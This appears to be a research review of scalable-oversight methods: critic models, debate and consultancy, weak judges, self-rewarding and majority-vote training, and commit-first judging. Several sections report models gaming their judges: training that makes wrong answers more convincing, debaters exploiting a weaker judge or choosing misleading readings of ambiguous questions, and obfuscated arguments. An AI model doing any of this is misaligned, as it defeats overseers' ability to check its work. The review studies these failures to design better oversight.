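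CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, second raters who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without a critique. The critic evidently found some real faults, but it also determined which answers got a second look, and its critiques may have persuaded some raters.

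These tests mostly measured whether a reviewer noticed faults. A smaller experiment measured whether human judges reached the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem worked, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions gave them no significant help. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a working solution, but the critic, an early version, had one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs. Here *d* was too low for the judge's abilities to matter much.

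### Catching more faults means inventing more

Longer critiques catch more bugs and contain more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance without retraining the critic. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The researchers did not know which bonus size would be best for training a model, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each.

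The best setting depends on who reads the critique. Suppose a complaint has probability *q* of being real, a real complaint is worth *B* to the reader, and a false one costs *C*. The critic should include it when q·B is larger than (1 − q)·C, which means

q > C / (B + C).

A programmer who can test a complaint in a minute may gain ten times as much from a real complaint as they lose from a false one, so even a complaint with a 10% chance of being real is worth reading. A false complaint does much more harm when the judge can't test it, because it may lead them to reject a correct answer. A critic therefore needs to be more selective when the judge knows less.

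### Training critics by the revisions they lead to

Human ratings are expensive, and a rater may not recognise a valid criticism. Several groups have instead rewarded critics according to how well another model revises its answer using the critique. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the answers are programs, so the researchers could run the revised version against tests. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses preference judgements. The critic writes several critiques of each answer, another model writes several revisions from each critique, and the critique's reward depends on how its revisions compare with the original answer. This method needs no tests, but the reward is only as reliable as the preference judgements.

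*Critique-RL* (2025) found in preliminary experiments that a critic rewarded only for the revision could become too conservative and encourage the other model to leave its answers alone. The break-even condition for self-correction suggests why. Suppose criticism leads the model to fix 20% of its wrong answers and spoil 50% of its right ones. Criticising an answer then raises expected accuracy only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 71%. A critic can therefore do best by not reporting a fault that the other model couldn't repair, even though the report would be useful to a judge. *Critique-RL* avoids this by training the critic first to tell right answers from wrong ones, then to write useful feedback. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, similarly rewards both the score the critic gives an answer and the usefulness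 of its feedback.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

A critic may be wrong or dishonest, and a weak judge may not notice. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* as a safeguard. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, so each can expose the other's mistakes. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

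In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both debate and a single adviser with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and advisers could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always followed it would be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

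| Judge | Unaided | One adviser | Two opposed debaters | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and picking the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate when two debaters argued, because it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when a single adviser argued alone.

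Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Much of the benefit seems to come from these verified quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that judges in this experiment did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. When human judges were wrong after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually with badly chosen quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a story in which its answer was right.

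So the judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply in a form that was easy to check. A judge doesn't need to be an expert if they can understand the decisive passage once they see it.

### When the judge has the information but not the skill

Kenton and colleagues separated the two problems by testing nine sets of questions. In three sets, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters could read. In five others, on subjects including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and debaters had the same information, and the judge was usually a weaker model. The ninth set included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters throughout.

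| Judge | Debate against no help, article hidden | Debate against no help, same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest, though they all did even better when they could read it. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, only one of the four clearly benefited from debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so we can learn little from its result about weaker judges. The other three results suggest that debate helps much less when a judge lacks skill than when it lacks information.

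Debate still beat the single adviser on both kinds of text question, but the adviser was easy to beat because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the researchers counted only cases where it argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, the adviser was right on 84% of the text questions with no hidden article. Judges tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. In debates they were much better at resisting a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. On these questions, the weaker judges were more accurate overall with the single adviser, because it was usually right.

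Consultancy is closer to how people ordinarily use a language model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model or the people alone. A single adviser can therefore raise accuracy, but it can still mislead the judge when it is wrong.

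Pointing out a flaw isn't always enough to convince a judge, even when the judge has everything it needs to check it. The clearest evidence comes from 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best judge, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about simple logic, such as whether it follows from a list of statements that a certain cat is not herbivorous. In 11 of those, the judge's own faulty logic caused the error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge failed to use this. Kenton and colleagues read only failed debates, so the sample can't show how often judges miss flaws that debaters point out.

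The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. One question could not be settled without outside information.

### A critic has to be better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which a critic does help a judge who lacks skill. A strong model wrote an answer and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree, so neither copy had to argue for something it had judged false. A weaker model then accepted or rejected the answer. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

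The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it, and recall is the share of relevant cases in which the judge gives it. Macro-F1 averages the two, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most of the answers are correct. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the evidence themselves, instead of just summarising what the others had written.

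| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
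| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

A judge could benefit from advice even when it was poor at the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but gained 14 points. The puzzles may be unusually favourable, because a judge can test a proposed rule on the example grids even if it could not have found the rule itself. On the programming problems, a critic can name an input that makes the program fail.

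In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. The judge improved largely by accepting fewer wrong answers, and its false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after reading the critic's response. Because each pairing met either both conditions or neither, these five pairings can't show which condition matters more. The result for the large Qwen pairing also depended on the prompt, as a simpler one halved the gain to 7.3 points.

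A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so someone who trusted the critic could have taken its verdict directly and done about as well. Having a judge check the critic is more valuable when the critic might be misleading, but this experiment didn't include dishonest critics.

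### Whether persuasive wrong arguments win

A wrong argument is most likely to mislead a judge when nobody opposes it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. Both models were more accurate when a single adviser argued for the right answer, and much less accurate when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Their accuracy varied less when they read a debate.

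Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, whereas with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

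The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance, so guessing after the debate would also have raised it to about 50%. The final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, because the percentages imply 92 participants, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. Confident judges were right more often. When the researchers combined these participants with others who read a debate before a group discussion, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

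Most of the model judges already knew the answers, so they are a poor test of an ignorant judge. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, had some ability to pick the true statement but lost it after reading arguments for both, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. Kenton and colleagues found a similar result with Gemma 7B, and both judges would have done better without the debate.

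Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss a debate after reading it. They instructed some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The instructions may have made some judges keep the false belief, so these figures don't cleanly measure how persuasive the wrong arguments were. They do suggest that copies of the same model are a poor safeguard against one another's mistakes.

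There may also be arguments that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can refute. Elasky and colleagues describe the worry about *obfuscated arguments*, which are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate. If a long argument contains a mistake that the honest debater can't find, the judge never gets the short, checkable objection that debate relies on. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even if the debater finds the mistake, exposing it helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

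Training debaters to win could make either problem worse, because they are then rewarded according to the judge's verdict. Early results are mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds less reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task well, with debate than with ordinary training on a model judge's scores. But Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which a weaker model was the judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

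## Training and selecting answers by a model's own verdict

Debate training teaches a model to persuade a separate judge. A simpler approach uses one model, which writes answers, scores them and learns from its own scores. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The model wrote four answers to each instruction and scored each out of 5, and the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. Two rounds of this raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. But the model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and the average length of its answers more than doubled, which may have influenced both its own scoring and GPT-4's choices. Yuan and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

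### A higher pass rate with no gain in accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that it can. (This is not the Zhou who led *Variation in Verification*.) The main experiment used Qwen3 4B, a small model that solves about 93% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems when it can reason first. Zhou switched off its reasoning and made it reply in a fixed format, with a final answer and a trace of its working. This kept its accuracy at about 21%, so the judge had many wrong answers to assess.

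Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, and accepted those that scored at least 0.5.
3. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question, and trained the model to make the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

After two rounds, Zhou compared the model's answers to 1,319 test problems with the published solutions, which were not used in training. The share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between the two was already 51 points before training, because the untrained model accepted 65% of its wrong answers, and it grew to 74 points afterwards.

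Training might have made the model more lenient in judging its own answers. To rule this out, Zhou had the untrained version judge answers from before and after the first round of training, on a smaller set of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than the earlier ones and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

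The training method didn't cause the problem either. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the known solution and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose accuracy stayed flat when a judge supplied the reward but rose by 5.4 points when the reward came from known answers.

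### Why low accuracy leaves the most room

The gap depends on accuracy and on the judge's two error rates. Write *a* for the share of answers that are correct. The judge accepts a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the rest, so

pass rate = a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR.

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)·FPR − a·(1 − TPR).

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that FPR and TPR are both 1 and the gap equals 1 − a. This limit follows from arithmetic, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Zhou's experiments show how close training pushes the gap to it.

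| Model and test | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

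When the model could reason, the gap was only 8.6 points, although this comes from a single run on a variant of the school mathematics test. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers, and the judge still accepted more than half of them. On TruthfulQA the gap was negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

Low accuracy can also mean that a model trained on the answers it accepts learns mostly from wrong ones. Before training, Qwen3 4B accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 209 were right and 791 wrong, so it accepted roughly 201 right answers and 515 wrong ones. About 72% of the accepted answers were wrong. If accuracy had been 83.6% with the same error rates, about 12% would have been wrong. Training on the set that is 72% wrong mostly teaches the model to produce wrong answers that look right,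 which may also be easier for it than learning to solve the problem.

In a field the model doesn't know, it would probably also judge worse. Zhou's experiment can't show this, because the model could solve nearly all the problems and only the answer format kept it from doing so, but evidence from other set-ups points the same way. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that models exploited a judge only on hard problems, even though the judges had reference answers.

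Training on a model's verdicts sometimes works. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses as its reward a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is right. This reward raised the score of Qwen3 1.7B on a mathematics test by 4.65 points, with no sign that the model was exploiting the judge. On 1,758 training problems that the model had mostly failed before, the reward still helped, but less than an answer key did. The judge's estimates were also too high on these problems, averaging 28% when only 17% of the answers were right.

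A training run may also look safe only because it ended before the model began to fail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations improved at first, but much later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. In a field with no answer key, experts might be able to supply that many answers.

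### Why more judges barely help

One safeguard is to have other models check the answers. Zhou gave the 4B model's answers to judges that were not used in its training. The last two columns give the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), which is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training | TPR − FPR, before | After |
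|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge, including those from other developers, accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Requiring three judges to agree was hardly stricter than using Llama alone, and the trio accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers over three runs.

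The trio does so badly because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing and half look clumsy, and that each judge independently accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. All three then accept 73% (0.9³) of the convincing answers and almost none of the clumsy ones, or 36.5% of wrong answers overall. Each judge accepts half of all wrong answers, so if their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5% (0.5³). Training makes the problem worse by turning clumsy wrong answers into convincing ones.

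Zhou then used the three judges' unanimous approval as the reward. The share of the model's wrong answers that the trio accepted rose from 41% to 73%, but accuracy did not improve. For Qwen3 14B, which was not used in the reward, the share rose from 56% to 85%. The model had evidently learned to write answers that convince judges in general.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then a panel of *k* judges is worth

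k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent judges. On the main test φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other tests, the panel did worse than its best member.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time. That is much better than 72%, but nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result for preference judgements, where ten judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent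 ones. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not remove the shared errors.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if it was unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. With commit-first judging, in which the judge commits to its own answer first and accepts only a match, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate answer throughout. That comparison used the set of 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. On the full test set, Zhou hid the candidate answer until the judge had solved the problem, and the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

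The reason is simple. A commit-first judge can accept a wrong answer only if it has given that same wrong answer itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

FPR ≤ 1 − judge's solve rate.

Qwen3 4B solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%, assuming that seeing the candidate doesn't change the judge's own answer. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers often differ. The judge that accepted 71.9% far exceeded the limit, and Zhou concludes that the candidate had influenced, or *anchored*, the judge.

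Anchoring may explain only part of the improvement. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its scores and a brief explanation, while in the Gemma experiments the judge that solved problems first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The extra tokens for working through the calculations may also have helped. Separating the two effects would require giving the ordinary judge the same limit.

Zhou also used the version with the hidden candidate as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This kept the pass rate from being inflated, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly the same. The training was short, so it is weak evidence of how much a model could eventually learn from such a reward.

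The protection is much weaker when the judge can't solve most of the problems. A judge that solves 20% of them will accept only about 20% of right answers and may accept up to 80% of wrong ones, depending on how often it makes the same mistake as the candidate. If 100 out of 1,000 answers are right, it accepts about 20 of the right ones. If it makes the same mistake on 1% of the wrong answers, it also accepts 9 of those, and about 69% of the answers it accepts are right. If it makes the same mistake on 30% of them, it accepts 270 wrong answers, and only about 7% of the answers it accepts are right.

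Models can repeat many of their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models retried questions about medical images that they had answered wrongly, without seeing their earlier answers. They gave a wrong answer compatible with the first one 79% of the time. In commit-first judging, the judge commits to its own answer first. When the same model writes and judges, this method mostly rewards it for agreeing with itself, which is close to a majority-vote reward.

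### Choosing among programs without training

A judge can cause the same problem when it only selects answers and no model is trained on its verdicts. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then used the same model to pick one that it accepted. With one program to choose from, the share accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With 16, the difference was 59 points, while the share passing the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. This judge accepted 45% of wrong programs, so a set of 16 wrong programs would nearly always contain one that it accepted.

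Making the judge write its own solution first reduced the difference from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3 8B. It increased the difference from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7B model, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

A judge can still select correct answers that a vote would miss. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a judge that read the candidates' full reasoning solved seven more grid puzzles than a majority vote did. On one of them, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer, 8 gave another, and only one candidate was right. The judge identified an ambiguity in how the examples treated the edges and used its two permitted guesses to cover both readings.

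*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested selection with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them using a widely used evaluation tool, set up as its documentation recommends. In each of 12 rounds, Sonnet wrote eight programs, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next round. The judge and a set of tests that the search could use each contributed half of the score. Gozel counted a program as falsely approved if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of tests.

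Two of the tasks were so easy for Sonnet that nothing went wrong. For the other tasks, the table shows the number of falsely approved programs out of 96 in each of two runs.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge | Judge's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval merging | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | correct |
| Duration parsing | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | wrong |

In interval merging, the program has to combine ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. Given 1–2 and 2–3, it should return 1–3. The faulty programs also joined 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. None of the tests available to the search covered that case. The ordinary judge correctly described what the faulty line did, but treated this as what the task required and gave it as a reason for a perfect score.

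For commit-first judging, Opus wrote its own solution once, before any scoring, and Gozel compared every candidate with it. On interval merging, Opus's solution was correct and the false approvals disappeared. On duration parsing (reading a length of time from text), Opus's solution accepted malformed text, so a correct program could lose marks for rejecting it.

The harm is clearer in the final programs than in the totals. With the ordinary judge, both duration runs ended with fully correct programs despite the earlier false approvals. With the commit-first judge, one run ended with programs that passed 95.8% of the separate tests on average. The other stayed at 66.7%, the same score as Opus's own solution, while its evaluation score was 0.99. That run had apparently settled on the judge's mistake, though one run isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

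Few developers seem to use commit-first judging. Gozel examined 24 judging set-ups supplied with eight popular evaluation tools, and none of them used it. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, similar to the instruction that failed for Zhou. Gozel traced all nine to the same original prompt through a copied typing error.

### Testing the judge on the task

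Since a commit-first judge depends on its own solutions, Gozel suggests checking them first. The judge attempts each task a few times, and hidden tests check its solutions. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus solved interval merging in one of its three attempts, and Haiku solved it in all three. Neither solved duration parsing in any attempt.

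This fits most of the results. As an ordinary judge of interval merging, Haiku falsely approved only 4 of 96 programs, while Opus, the more expensive model, falsely approved 90 and 93. The result for duration parsing was a clear reason to avoid commit-first judging. Opus's one success in three on interval merging was also a reason to avoid it, yet commit-first judging worked on that task in both runs. Opus may have been lucky in the solutions it committed to, so it would be safer to test the particular solution that will serve as the standard.

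Gozel's evidence is also limited to four small tasks, with two runs for each main comparison and one for Haiku. Gozel, the only author, is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the tests and the records of every run. Zhou's experiments have more runs, but most use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the training experiments rely mainly on school mathematics. Both papers provide good evidence that these failures can occur, but neither shows how common they are in practice.

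Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, propose a similar test and work out when a judge has to fail it. They assume that a judge without a reference answer privately solves the question and accepts only matching answers. If a question has *k* possible answers, the judge solves a share *c* of such questions, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, then

TPR = c

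FPR = (1 − c) / (k − 1).

With four options and a solve rate of 40%, the judge accepts 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. At 25%, the rate expected from guessing, it accepts 25% of both, so its verdicts don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A judge therefore has to solve the questions more often than chance to be useful, and more often still if it shares the candidate's mistakes. The formula applies only where judging amounts to solving, so a judge that can check an answer more easily than it can solve the question may do better than the formula predicts.

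Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of a set of research mathematics questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%. Its scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then let a judge that had failed their test decide which changes to keep in another model's written instructions. On the mathematics questions, the model using the final instructions got 23.8% right, compared with 35.0% when the decisions were random and 36.3% when they were based on known answers. On factual questions, a judge that passed the test kept no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the useful ones, and did no better overall than random decisions. These results are preliminary because each setup was run only two or three times, but they suggest that a judge can pass the test and still be of little use.

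Published scores are a poor substitute for running the test, because they can depend on how researchers count unfinished answers. Sonnet's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 84.0% if Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished, and 62.6% if they counted unfinished ones as failures. Leaving out unfinished questions can inflate a score because a model is more likely to reach its length limit on questions it can't solve.

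## Training a model on its own majority answer or confidence

When a model judges its own answers by solving the problem again, it mostly rewards agreement with itself. Some training methods skip the judging and reward that agreement directly, or reward the model's confidence. Neither reward needs an answer key, so in principle a model could train this way on questions that nobody has answered.

### The two rewards

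Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a *majority-vote reward*. The model answers a question several times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

Training then usually subtracts the group's average reward, so an answer becomes more likely only if it scored above that average. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model gives 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 9, 20 and 7. The label is 15, which is wrong. The average reward is 3/8, so each 15 gets +0.625 and every other answer gets −0.375. Training on this question alone would make the model answer 15 more often and 12 less often.

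Intuitor (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) rewards *self-certainty*. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the formula as

reward = average of KL(U ‖ p) over all tokens in the answer.

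Here p is the model's set of probabilities, U gives every token the same probability, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of the difference between the two. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

KL(U ‖ p) = −ln V − (1/V) × (sum of ln pᵢ over the vocabulary).

If a model had only four tokens to choose from, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give a reward of 0.12, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 2.08. The model therefore gets a higher reward for answers it wrote with more confidence, whether or not they are right.

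### Large early gains, with a caveat

TTRL trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the questions from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, without giving it the answers. The model's accuracy on those same questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite this result in *Checking the Checkers*, their review of 58 studies of faulty rewards.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2% after training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that single answers after training were also right more often than the vote had been before it. A model that had only learned to repeat its old majority answers could not have beaten that earlier vote.

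Some of these gains may have little to do with the reward. When other researchers gave the same model random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The model had probably seen many of the problems before. Gupta and Joshi think this could make every result for the model on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 unreliable.

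### Mostly right rewards from mostly wrong labels

According to Gupta and Joshi, 37% of the majority labels were right when TTRL training began, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because wrong answers rarely match a wrong majority. Suppose the right answer is again 12, but the model never finds it and gives 15, 15, 9, 20, 7, 3, 4 and 31. The label, 15, is wrong, but the six other answers are also wrong and correctly get a reward of 0, so six of the eight rewards are right.

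When the label is right, all the rewards are right. If every question had the same number of answers, about 87% of the rewards on questions with a wrong label must have been right.

The 92% still overstates the quality of the training signal. When a question's label is wrong, every answer that gets a 1 is wrong, and the only correct rewards are the zeros given to other wrong answers. In the example, each 15 gets +0.75 and the other answers get −0.25, so training on this question still pushes the model towards 15. The share of correct rewards also falls if the model gives the wrong answer more consistently. If it answered 15 all eight times, every reward would be wrong.

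### Sharpening and collapse

He and colleagues argue that majority-vote and confidence rewards both lead to *sharpening*, which makes the answers a model already prefers more likely. Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer. With a reward of 1 or 0, the earlier formula for training with a drift penalty of strength β becomes

new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one such update and to 99% after five. Each real training step makes only part of this update. He et al. prove that the answer's probability p still approaches 1, as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step raises p. This holds whether the answer is right or wrong.

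To see this on real problems, they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of the problems, the model only became surer of its original answer. On the other three, it changed two wrong answers to right ones and one right answer to a wrong one.

They then trained the same model with majority votes on about 17,000 problems. At first it matched, and sometimes beat, a copy trained on true answers on three contest tests. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, which researchers call *collapse*. He and colleagues adjusted four training settings for five rewards, but nearly every combination eventually failed. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

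The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was self-certainty or majority voting.

Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models that lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed level or rose. Sharpening would cause such losses on problems that a model solves only occasionally.

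### Weaker models fail sooner

In experiments by He and colleagues, how soon a run collapsed depended mostly on the model. They defined collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were right. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach it. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers, so the researchers propose a short majority-vote run as a test of whether a model is ready for such training. Measuring collapse by their definition requires knowing which rewards are right, although they say the test needs no answer key.

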